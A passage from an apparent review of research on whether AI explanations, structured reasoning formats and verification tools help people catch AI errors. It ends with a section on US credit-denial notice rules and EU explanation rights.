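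*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld offer this as a reason why so many experiments had found that explanations did not improve decisions. On their account, it isn't enough for an explanation to be easy to understand or to describe how the AI reasoned. They also argue that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. For example, a lender can read an excellent explanation of why an applicant is likely to repay and still have to wait years to learn whether the applicant does.

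By extension, explanations should help most when checking them takes much less effort than solving the problem, and help little when the effort is about the same. Palod and colleagues designed their study so that people could not check the answers. If this account is right, none of the explanations should have helped much. The 7.3-point gain is compatible with that because its interval includes zero. If a larger study confirmed the gain, the account would have to explain it.

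Relying on an AI may still be sensible when people can't check its answer. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. For example, a person who would guess right half the time follows a good strategy by accepting an answer from a system known to be right nine times in ten, even if that answer turns out to be wrong. The experiments in this section mostly judge reliance by outcome, which can make a reasonable user look careless.

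### Law school questions and visual puzzles

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, ran similar experiments on two different tasks. In one, participants answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, by reading a short passage and picking one of four options. In the other, they solved visual puzzles like those in intelligence tests, working out the pattern in a grid of shapes and picking the missing panel from eight candidates. Participants in both experiments saw ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them.

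Cohen and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the AI when it was right, and how often they recovered when it was wrong. Recovery is stricter than rejecting a wrong answer, because the person must also choose the correct one. These are the results for the law questions, with 20 people in each group:

| What people saw | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery when it was wrong | Accuracy |
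|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the model's explanations agreed with more right answers and corrected more wrong ones than the other groups did. They were also the only group to beat the 60% that the AI would have scored alone. Their gain in accuracy over each of the other groups was statistically significant. The gain in corrections is less certain because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic, 22.30, for both measures, and one of the two is probably a copying error. Even with the explanations, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

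On the visual puzzles, people who saw a model's explanation recovered from 16.2% of errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw a probability for each option. With 20 people per group and four wrong answers each, that is 13 recoveries against 30. The difference across all four AI-assisted groups was not significant. The test statistic was 7.59, just below the 7.81 needed at the usual 5% threshold, so the published p-value of .055 is correct. Accuracy was 24.6% without the AI and 53.5% to 60.5% with it, with no significant differences between the kinds of AI help.

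The comparison between explanations and probabilities used different models and different puzzles, a problem that a larger sample would not have fixed. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from DCNet, a network built for such puzzles. Each model had to be wrong on exactly four puzzles, so the two groups saw different sets. DCNet's mistakes may simply have been easier to notice.

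Cohen and colleagues made stronger claims in an earlier version of the paper. They described a "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations raise confidence and reliance without improving performance, and wrote that explanations did worse than probabilities on the puzzles. They also argued for selective automation, a rule that takes the AI's answer when its most probable option leads the next by more than ten percentage points and otherwise keeps the person's own. The current version, whose wording fits the data better, reports no significant differences between kinds of help on the puzzles. It still gives selective automation's score of 69.5%, but as a calculation from the responses of the 20 people who saw probabilities, since nobody used the rule.

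A smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle reproduced part of the paradox. Twenty-seven people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but barely changed their confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a scale of 1 to 5. Seeing the explanation or heatmap then raised their confidence to 3.81 without improving their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

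The contrast between the two tasks fits the idea that explanations help when they are easy to check. A reader can see whether a short passage supports a one-sentence reason. To check a sentence about rotating shapes, the reader must find the shapes and work out the rotation, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle.

But the tasks also differed in which options the AI explained, and this could account for much of the result. ChatGPT-5 wrote a sentence or two about every option in the law questions, while for the puzzles the model explained only the answer it had chosen. When the AI got a law question wrong, readers could therefore compare its comment on the correct option with its comment on the one it chose. This format is closer to the two-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' study than to an ordinary explanation.

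People who saw the expert-written explanations scored 17 points lower than people who saw the model's, which is also hard to account for. The expert explanations came mostly from a commercial LSAT guide, and those for correct answers were at most two sentences long, so they should have been easy to check. Either something other than ease of checking matters a great deal, or short professional explanations are harder to check than they look.

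### Predictions with nothing to check

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, chose tasks in which an explanation could hardly help anyone verify the answer. Their 320 participants used a table of facts to judge whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student passed a class. The student facts included weekly study time, absences and the parents' education. GPT-4o's prediction appeared with the table, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, depending on the group.

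GPT-4o had the same facts as the participants, so its explanations could only arrange those facts into a story. Participants could confirm that the student studied five to ten hours a week, but they could not determine from this whether the student passed.

No style of explanation measurably changed accuracy, although Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower it. People did follow the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. Much of the extra agreement came from cases where the AI was wrong, according to an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. As in the invented example at the start of the section, r and w rose together.

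People who read the extremely persuasive version took much longer to decide and followed the AI less often than those who read the neutral version, possibly because the exaggerated language put them off. A plain explanation could therefore be riskier than an obvious sales pitch, since readers have less reason to resist it.

Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right. The explanations still increased reliance on wrong predictions over the 20 decisions, though the experiment had no comparison group without feedback.

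### Errors on the page and steps left out

Readers can sometimes spot a flaw in an explanation without knowing the answer to the question. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which flaws they notice. Each of 800 participants saw one image with a short description of a social situation, an AI's judgement of whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning behind that judgement. In most cases the researchers had planted a flaw in the reasoning by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail absent from the image and description. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

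| Flaw in the reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About 15% of people reported an error when there was none, so only around 24 percentage points of the 39.4% detection rate for missing steps reflect a real ability to notice them. This fits well with the idea that people catch errors more often when checking takes little effort. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by looking at the picture. To notice a missing step, the reader has to work out what a complete argument would need, which is close to making the argument themselves.

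Missing steps were also the most common flaw in ordinary use. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 examine unaltered reasoning from six models, it found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the texts. Some of these may be harmless. People often leave obvious steps out of arguments, and participants who passed over a gap may have filled it in correctly. Still, participants who missed a flaw agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as those who read flawless reasoning.

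The researchers also varied the tone, replacing words such as "might" with "definitely" or the reverse. People reported errors in 50.4% of hedged texts and 40.5% of confident ones, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages are too low to cover only the flawed texts, so they seem to include the flawless ones, and part of the difference could come from fewer false alarms. But confident wording gave readers no new facts to check, so if it made them less likely to report errors, it did so by discouraging them from looking.

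The moral judgements in this study had no agreed answer to look up, and Park and colleagues asked every participant directly about errors. Most people reading a chatbot's reply are not asked about errors, so they might miss more of them.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied inconsistencies in explanations using general knowledge questions that have right answers. Explanations by themselves increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A contradiction is a useful warning for someone who knows nothing about the subject, but only if the model contradicts itself when it is wrong. Training models to write more consistent text could remove this warning even if the answers are still wrong.

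### Evidence that readers can see

Kim and colleagues found that sources did better, reducing reliance on wrong answers and increasing appropriate reliance on right ones. A source gives the reader something outside the model's own text to compare with the answer. Kim and colleagues caution that junk pages or broken links would presumably not have this effect.

A quotation from the question can serve the same purpose without the reader having to open anything. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied nine teams of experienced trivia players in tournaments with AI teammates. In one part of the game, a team gave its own answer, then saw answers from two AI agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and settled on a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Choosing one of the two AI answers at random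 would have been right 59.4% of the time.

Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one round, one agent agreed with the players' answer at 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer at 80%. The players preferred the second agent's explanation because it cited the text of the question, and they switched to its answer, which was correct. These players could tell whether a clue fitted an answer even when they hadn't thought of that answer themselves, so checking an answer was much easier for them than coming up with one.

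Players did not always look for the right things in an explanation, though. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the AI agents' explanations and tested how well each predicted whether the answer was correct and whether players chose it. A language model's ratings of how well an explanation showed understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was were among the best predictors of correctness, at 76% and 72%. The features that predicted players' choices were more superficial, such as the presence of quotations (70%) and similarity to the question's wording. Only grounding in evidence was among the top six predictors for both. A model could therefore lead players to choose a wrong answer by quoting the question often in its explanation.

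The researchers observed games without randomly assigning explanations, so the agents that cited clues may also have been better in other ways. Explanations also played a small part in most decisions. When the researchers coded the teams' reasons for revising an answer, they attributed 54.8% to agreement between the AIs and only 4.4% to explanations.

Comparing two answers takes about as little effort as a check can, but it can mislead. When one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right one 64.5% of the time. The study's 23 players were all experienced, so it is also unclear what a novice would do with a cited clue. Someone who has never heard of the composer a clue refers to can confirm that the clue appears in the text, but not that it points to the answer.

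### People who do not check

Whether people check an AI's answer depends on more than effort. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which more than a few people did not use a check that took one click. In the experiment, reported in *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people put a question to what they believed was a new AI health assistant. It gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

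Participants got a reply containing false information, written in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. They were more likely to find the false information credible in the highly conversational style. The reply also came with either no way to verify it, a small icon warning that it might be wrong, an optional button that checked it, or a button they had to press before continuing. The icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and fewer than half did so when it was optional.

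Because every reply was wrong, the experiment could measure w but not r. A button that made people distrust everything would have looked just as successful as one that helped them tell true claims from false ones. The people who chose to press the button may also have been more sceptical to begin with.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) suggests that such differences between people matter. Participants searched for information with a chatbot and had access to fact-checking tools, but many still relied on the chatbot's answers. Some always checked and others never did, and the researchers attribute the decision to check to characteristics of the users. Warm replies made participants agree with more of the chatbot's incorrect answers. Those who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, although they may have been more careful in general.

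A theory based on the effort of checking does not easily explain why warmth or a chatty style makes false claims more credible, because neither makes a claim easier to check. Fok and Weld's account covers when an explanation can help, but not what happens when a reader finds checking too difficult or doesn't think of it. The experiments suggest that these readers often judge the text by its tone and fluency rather than ignore it.

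The account also risks becoming circular, because none of these experiments compared the time people needed to check an explanation with the time they needed to solve the problem unaided. Without those measurements, researchers could call an explanation quick to check just because it helped. A fairer test would time both tasks first, using explanations of the same length from the same model, and use the difference to predict which explanations would help people catch errors.

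## Reasoning set out in a fixed format

If people catch more errors when checking is easy, designers can try to make it easier. One way is to have the model set out its reasoning in the same labelled parts every time, so that readers know where to find the facts it started from, the assumptions it made and the result of each step. Similarly, an inspector who doubts a total on a tax form can go straight to the lines it came from.

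Readers of ordinary reasoning text have to work out which sentences are facts, guesses or results, and also judge whether those sentences are right. Psychologists call the effort of sorting the sentences "extraneous" cognitive load because it comes from the presentation and not from the problem. A fixed format is supposed to remove the need for this sorting so that readers can concentrate on judging.

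### A tagged solution, step by step

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) designed a format with six tags. "Fact" and "Question" mark what the model takes from the problem. "Goal" marks the aim of a step, "Premise" marks what the step assumes, and "Partial" marks its result. "Final" marks the answer.

Here is an invented problem: Mina buys 4 boxes of 25 tea bags. She gives away 1 box and uses 12 bags. How many bags are left? In free text, a model might write: "Four boxes of 25 make 100 tea bags. Giving away a box leaves 75, and using 12 more leaves 63." The tagged version would look something like this:

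| No. | Tag | Content | Refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fact | Mina buys 4 boxes of 25 tea bags | |
| 2 | Fact | She gives away 1 box and uses 12 bags | |
| 3 | Question | How many bags are left? | |
| 4 | Goal | Find how many bags she bought | |
| 5 | Premise | There are 4 boxes with 25 bags in each | 1 |
| 6 | Partial | 4 × 25 = 100 bags | 5 |
| 7 | Goal | Find how many bags have gone | |
| 8 | Premise | She gave away a box of 25 bags and used 12 more | 1, 2 |
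| 9 | Partial | 25 + 12 = 37 bags | 8 |
| 10 | Goal | Find how many bags are left | 3 |
| 11 | Final | 100 − 37 = 63 bags | 6, 9 |

The model writes each row as a line of marked-up text, such as `<Partial ref=[#5]>4 × 25 = 100 bags</Partial>`. It picks up the format from one worked example in its instructions, so developers don't have to retrain it. A short program called a parser then looks for the opening tag, references, content and closing tag. The model may not follow the pattern exactly, so the parser tolerates slips such as an unclosed tag, and shows the plain text if it can't parse the rest.

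The user sees each step in its own block, without the markup. Clicking on a part highlights everything it depends on. If the model had written in row 8 that Mina gave away one bag instead of one box, it would have counted 13 bags gone and 87 left. A user who noticed the mistake could attach a comment to that step. The system would keep the earlier steps, add the comment, and have the model rewrite the rest.

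Each step is also meant to make sense by itself, so that a reader can check it without remembering the others. Row 8 therefore repeats from row 1 that a box holds 25 bags.

### What the tags did for models and for readers

Schröppel first tested whether the format made models worse at solving problems, using 1,319 school mathematics questions.

| Model | Accuracy, tagged | Accuracy, ordinary | Length, tagged | Length, ordinary |
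|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 95.9% | 95.3% | 1,089 tokens | 345 tokens |
| Gemma (27 billion) | 94.3% | 94.1% | 1,115 tokens | 301 tokens |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 48.7% | 36.7% | 1,172 tokens | 338 tokens |

The two larger models did equally well with or without the tagged format, and the smallest improved by 12 percentage points with it. This improvement suggests that the format can change how a model solves a problem as well as how it presents its reasoning.

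The tagged solutions were more than three times as long. Some of the extra length is markup that users never see, but the reasoning itself is also wordier because each step has to repeat things to make sense by itself.

In an online experiment, 80 people then checked the largest model's solutions to four word problems. Two of the solutions were wrong. One group saw tagged solutions in the interactive display, and the other saw ordinary step-by-step text. Participants who thought an answer was wrong could say why and get a new one.

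| | Tagged (37 people) | Ordinary (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, from 1 to 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, from 1 to 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| First answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who spotted at least one wrong answer | 13 | 24 |
| Wrong answers put right, among those people | 36% | 60% |

People found the tagged format easier and more useful, but they were no better at judging answers. Someone who accepted all four solutions without reading them would have scored 50%, so neither group did well. In the tagged group, 24 of the 37 people missed both wrong answers.

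All three measures of performance favoured ordinary text, though Schröppel found no significant difference in how well people judged or corrected answers. More people spotted an error with ordinary text (56%) than with the fixed format (35%), but this difference falls just short of significance (p ≈ .06). The evidence for the fixed format's higher ratings is not strong either. Schröppel used a two-sided test for performance but a one-sided test for the ratings, which can detect only an improvement. With a two-sided test, the gain in rated usefulness would not have been significant (p ≈ .09).

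The two groups also saw different solutions, because the model solved the problems separately in each format, so the mistakes in the tagged solutions may have been harder to spot. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit of the structure. This is plausible, but testing it would require tagged and untagged solutions of the same length.

### Plans, subproblems and plain steps

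Lim and colleagues compared six layouts in their experiment with planted errors:

- a direct answer, from a prompt that did not ask for reasoning
- plain step-by-step text
- five separate solutions, with the majority answer
- a plan, followed by a solution that carries it out
- a list of smaller questions, answered in order
- a general template for that type of problem, followed by a solution based on it

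The researchers kept only the problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six layouts, which left 27 of 140. They planted errors in some of the solutions to nine of these. Each of the 50 participants, recruited in university classes, looked for errors in all six layouts of one problem.

| Layout | Chosen as most helpful | Flawed solutions flagged | Faulty step located | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
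| Direct answer | 6% | 25 of 26 (96%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| Plain steps | 22% | 22 of 24 (92%) | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |
| Five solutions | 0% | 43 of 46 (93%) | 30 of 41 (73%) | 13 of 104 (13%) |
| Plan | 26% | 23 of 24 (96%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Subproblems | 22% | 24 of 26 (92%) | 19 of 21 (90%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Template | 14% | 26 of 27 (96%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |

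The layout made almost no difference to whether people flagged a flawed solution. The detection rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because participants saw several versions of the same problem, some flawed and some not, and could notice an error by comparing them. The researchers also counted "I cannot determine" as flagging an error, which raises both the detection and false alarm rates.

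The results were different for finding the faulty step. Among people who pointed to a particular step, 95% chose the right one in plain text, compared with 57% for plans and 52% for templates. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. But plain text did only slightly better than subproblems, and the difference in false alarms between them comes down to three solutions. The layouts also contained different errors, since only subproblems and templates had errors planted in the general knowledge questions.

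People who found the right step often couldn't say what was wrong with it. With plain text, 10 of 21 correctly identified the kind of error, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, compared with none of the 12 with plans.

The plan layout received the most votes for most helpful overall, but only 13 to plain text's 11. The mismatch was clearer when Lim and colleagues asked which layout best helped people evaluate a solution critically. Sixteen people chose subproblems and six chose plain steps, although subproblems had the most false alarms. Headings such as "plan" and "subproblem" may make people feel that they are examining a solution closely, but they did not make people agree on which step mattered most. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, plain steps scored 0.30, plans 0.26, subproblems 0.19 and templates 0.11.

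### The same reasoning in a different display

A different prompt produced each of these layouts, so they differed in wording and length as well as structure. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) kept the content the same in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They had a model tag the facts, steps, formulas, calculations and variables in each solution, then turned the tagged solution into one of four displays. One was ordinary text, and the other three were interactive: text that appeared one step at a time, lines resembling computer code, and a graph that linked each quantity to the ones it came from.

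The 125 students each checked ten solutions to school mathematics problems. They judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with ordinary text and 85.6% with the graph. The other interactive displays were in between, at 80.6% for stepwise text and 82.5% for code.

But nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90% and beaten all four groups. The displays might just have made students more suspicious. The students also had to name the faulty step, which suspicion alone would not help them do, and the graph's advantage was larger on that task, at 85.2% against 66.1%. This is the best evidence here that structure helps people find errors. However, each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides very little information about false alarms.

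All three interactive displays put the problem and a summary of its facts beside the solution, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared. The three did not differ significantly, so these shared features may have mattered more than the graph. In the tea bag example, a reader could see "1 box" in the problem next to "1 bag" in the solution without scrolling back to search.

Coloured highlights can also mislead. *HoT* (2025) describes a format in which the model tags facts in the question and the places where its answer uses them, and the display highlights both. The researchers compared these answers with untagged copies. With highlights, people decided about 15 seconds faster and correctly judged more of the right answers (84.5% against 78.8%), but they correctly judged fewer of the wrong ones (54.8% with highlights). The highlights tended to make people believe the answer.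 A highlight shows that the answer mentions a fact from the question, but people can easily take it to mean that the answer uses the fact properly.

### Sorting a long reasoning text afterwards

A structured display can also help with raw reasoning text, which is often long and repetitive. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to sort DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into four phases: defining the problem, exploring a first solution, checking and refining it, and giving the final answer. The second model also summarised smaller parts of each phase and gave them labels such as "pausing to rethink" or "try alternative". Users could click through from the summaries to the original text.

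The researchers made two displays, one with a block for each phase and one with a timeline on which longer phases took up more space. Eighteen people used both displays and the raw text, each with a different problem.

| | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median ease of use, from 1 to 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Median workload, from 0 to 100 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15 |
| Median quality of people's summaries, from 0 to 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
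| Identified when the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Correctly judged the model's answer | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

All but one participant preferred a visual display to the raw text. One participant called the raw text "a book without chapters". With the displays, people also wrote better summaries of the model's strategy and estimated much more accurately how much of the text was devoted to checking. The improvement in estimates is weak evidence of better comprehension, because the displays showed the proportions.

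The displays did not help people judge whether the answer was right. The questions were so easy that nearly everyone succeeded with raw text, which left little room for improvement. One asked how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. The experiment shows that a structured display makes a long reasoning text easier to navigate, but not whether it would help people catch a wrong answer to a harder question.

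### Matching claims to evidence

In all of these formats, the reader still reads what a model wrote. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) introduces a display that compares a model's answer with its sources, one claim at a time, for researchers who ask a chatbot about scientific papers.

A language model first breaks each paper into separate claims, and the system finds sentences that support them. When the chatbot answers a question, the model also breaks the answer into claims and matches them with claims from the papers. Teal cards show the user the paper claims that appear in the answer, and red cards show relevant ones that the answer left out. A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers. The red cards are especially useful because a reader can't spot an omission just by reading the answer.

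To test the display, 26 NASA researchers edited two drafts of about 300 words that a model had written about papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one. For the other, they used a display that linked sentences to passages in the papers, as many commercial tools do. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

reliance = 1 − (words added, removed or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

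The measure ignored very common words and changes of word ending. A score of 1 means that the person changed nothing.

| | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in own edits and final text, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Usability and trust in the model fell significantly with PaperTrail, but confidence and reliance did not change, and people still kept about as much of the model's text.

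Time pressure probably explains some of this. Participants had about 20 minutes for each task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Martin-Boyle and colleagues also suggest that people spent their effort learning a crowded display instead of editing.

The reliance measure would give the same score to a person who checked every claim and found the draft sound as to one who never checked. The researchers also did not count the errors in the drafts or how many of them people fixed. So the lower trust might have been justified caution, or the red cards might have made a reasonable draft look bad.

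The matching can go wrong as well. In a separate test on biomedical abstracts, the system found 88% of the claims human readers had marked, but only 63% of the claims it extracted matched one of theirs. The researchers say most of the others were valid claims the readers had not listed separately. Even so, someone using PaperTrail has to trust one model's comparison to check another model's answer.

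### Why a consistent layout is not a faithful one

A parser can confirm that a solution has premises, results and references in the right places, but not that a premise played any part in producing the result. The model writes the tags the same way it writes everything else, so if a professor's opinion swayed it, it can omit that opinion from a line labelled "Premise" as easily as from a paragraph.

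The references have the same weakness. The reference to row 8 in row 9 of the tea bag solution is the model's own account of what it used. A reader can check that 37 follows from 25 and 12, but would need a deletion test like the one on the sheep problem to find out whether the model used row 8.

When a second model labels the reasoning text afterwards, the labels are that model's interpretation. Felder and colleagues say their system does not assess whether the reasoning text matches the internal processes of the model that wrote it. Yet one of their participants said confidence "comes from understanding how it got this result".

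Labels could still make some gaps easier to see. Park and colleagues point out that people who overlook a missing step may never ask whether the unstated premise is justified. A line for premises shows some of these assumptions, but the model selects which premise to include. For the broken refrigerator, it might write "the motor hums, so it has power", which is true, and leave out the assumption that there is no refrigerant leak.

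### What a format would need to expose errors

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model calculates the number of years between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model gives the launch year as 1992 and subtracts that from 2025. The subtraction is valid, but the date is wrong, as Hubble was launched in 1990. The solution would still be wrong if every step were perfectly labelled, and a reader who didn't know the launch date would have no reason to doubt it.

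Their system, ReasonDiag, therefore runs two kinds of check. It splits the reasoning into sentences, picks out those that make checkable claims, and links each to the premises it depends on. It checks factual claims by searching the web for evidence for and against them. It checks steps in an argument by translating the premises and conclusion into formal logic and using a program to test whether they fit together. The display marks suspect steps in red, along with later steps that depend on them, and users can click to see the reason.

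On 13 solutions containing 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag caught about 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of its warnings were correct. GPT-5, when asked to mark each sentence as right or wrong, caught 66% of the errors, and 43% of its warnings were correct. Chen and colleagues preferred to catch more errors because a missed one could leave the reader searching the whole text. That makes sense for someone auditing an important answer, but people who find that seven out of ten warnings are false might soon start to ignore the warnings.

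Sixteen people who tried ReasonDiag rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The study had no comparison group, and people in Schröppel's experiment also gave high ratings to a format that did not improve their judgement.

One of these users noticed another kind of error in an answer about baseball statistics. The model first hedged a figure with "but I'm not sure", then repeated it as if it were certain. A format could prevent this by attaching the doubt to the figure, so that every later step using the figure would also show the doubt.

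Programs can do some of the checking. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a method that turns reasoning text into explicit changes of state and checkable claims. A program tests what it can, a language model reviews the rest, and a report shows where the errors are so that the model can fix them. The method improved models' results on competition mathematics and planning tasks, but this doesn't show that it helps a person decide whether to believe an answer.

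For a reader, the most useful entries would be those that show what a claim rests on. The chatbot's statement that it had "ruled out a refrigerant leak" might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | There is no refrigerant leak |
| Source | The owner's message, which does not mention signs of a leak |
| Check | None; nobody has tested the pressure |
| Confidence | Low |
| What depends on it | The diagnosis of a faulty relay |

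An owner who read this would know that the leak was still possible and that a pressure test could settle it. But the "check" entry would be reliable only if the system filled it in from a log of the chatbot's actions, such as which pages it had opened. If the model wrote the entry, it could put "checked the manual" without having done so.

Five lines for every claim would recreate the length problem in Schröppel's format. A designer could reserve full entries for claims that the answer depends on and that the reader can't confirm from their own question. The leak would get a full entry, but the humming motor would not, since the owner can hear it.

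## Standard notices, labels and records

When a lender refuses a loan or a hospital adopts a risk score, an organisation is responsible for explaining the software, and law or official guidance often sets the form of the explanation. A credit-denial notice explains one decision about one person, but a label on a medical model or a public record of a government algorithm describes a system in general, so it can't show someone why a decision went against them.

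### From a credit score to a list of reasons

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The central requirement of Regulation B, which implements the Act, is that the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action" (quoted in the law firm WBK's summary, *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*). An adverse action is a refusal or a change for the worse, such as a lower credit limit.

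A lender has to work backwards from the score to find the reasons. Suppose Alex, the applicant who scored 31 when he needed 50, had applied to a lender with a traditional scorecard, on which each factor earns points. His payment record earned 5, and the lender needs a benchmark to judge whether that is low. The official commentary on Regulation B allows the average for applicants who only just passed, the average for all applicants, or any other method that gives similar results. The figures below are invented.

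| Factor | Alex's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants | Shortfall, just passed | Shortfall, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 5 | 12 | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| Credit already used | 4 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Recent applications | 8 | 9 | 15 | 1 | 7 |
| Number of loans | 6 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Time since last late payment | 8 | 9 | 5 | 1 | −3 |

A lender that gives Alex three reasons would list his payment record and the credit he has already used under either comparison. The third reason would be his number of loans if the lender compared him with people who barely passed, or his recent applications if it compared him with everyone. The lender doesn't have to disclose which comparison it made.

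A neural network does not assign points to factors, so the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with a method such as SHAP, which also depends on a comparison. Software can then match the largest negative contributions to stock phrases for the notice. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

Regulation B includes a sample form that lenders may copy. Its first part lists about two dozen reasons as tick boxes, including "length of employment", "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", "bankruptcy" and "other". If the lender used a credit report, another part names the agency that supplied it and explains how to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. It also has space for a credit score, the range of possible scores and the main factors behind the score. A lender may instead tell applicants that they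 have 60 days to ask for the reasons, so some applicants never see them.

This form helps applicants catch mistakes in the data. If the lender has ticked "bankruptcy" and Alex has never been bankrupt, he knows what to dispute. He learns much less about what to do next. Under the commentary, a lender can write "length of residence" without saying it was too short, so Alex might have to guess whether "number of loans" means too many or too few. Either is possible, as with the two models that had identical SHAP charts. The form also has no space for how much each reason counted or what score would have been enough.

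### The withdrawn guidance on AI models

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, once gave lenders more specific guidance on AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions by complex algorithms. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it required lenders to give precise reasons even if their models were too opaque for them to identify those reasons. They could not just tell applicants that they had failed to meet proprietary standards. A later circular, 2023-03, told lenders not to tick the nearest box on the sample form if it did not describe the real reason.

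The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed them in June 2026. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes the bureau's head, Russell Vought, who wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B. Lenders must still give applicants specific reasons, and under the regulation "failed to achieve a qualifying score" does not count as one. Lenders and applicants lost an official statement of how the existing rule applies to models that are hard for anyone to interpret. The bureau is now less likely to challenge a lender that ticks a vague box, although an applicant could still argue in court that the reason was inaccurate.

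### Why a formula was not enough

European law starts from a broader right to information, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained what that right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her a poor risk.

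The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The agency told CK that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand. When an Austrian court ordered a proper explanation, the agency added nothing, and the city authority in charge of enforcement accepted this.

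A court in Vienna then asked an expert what the agency owed her. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
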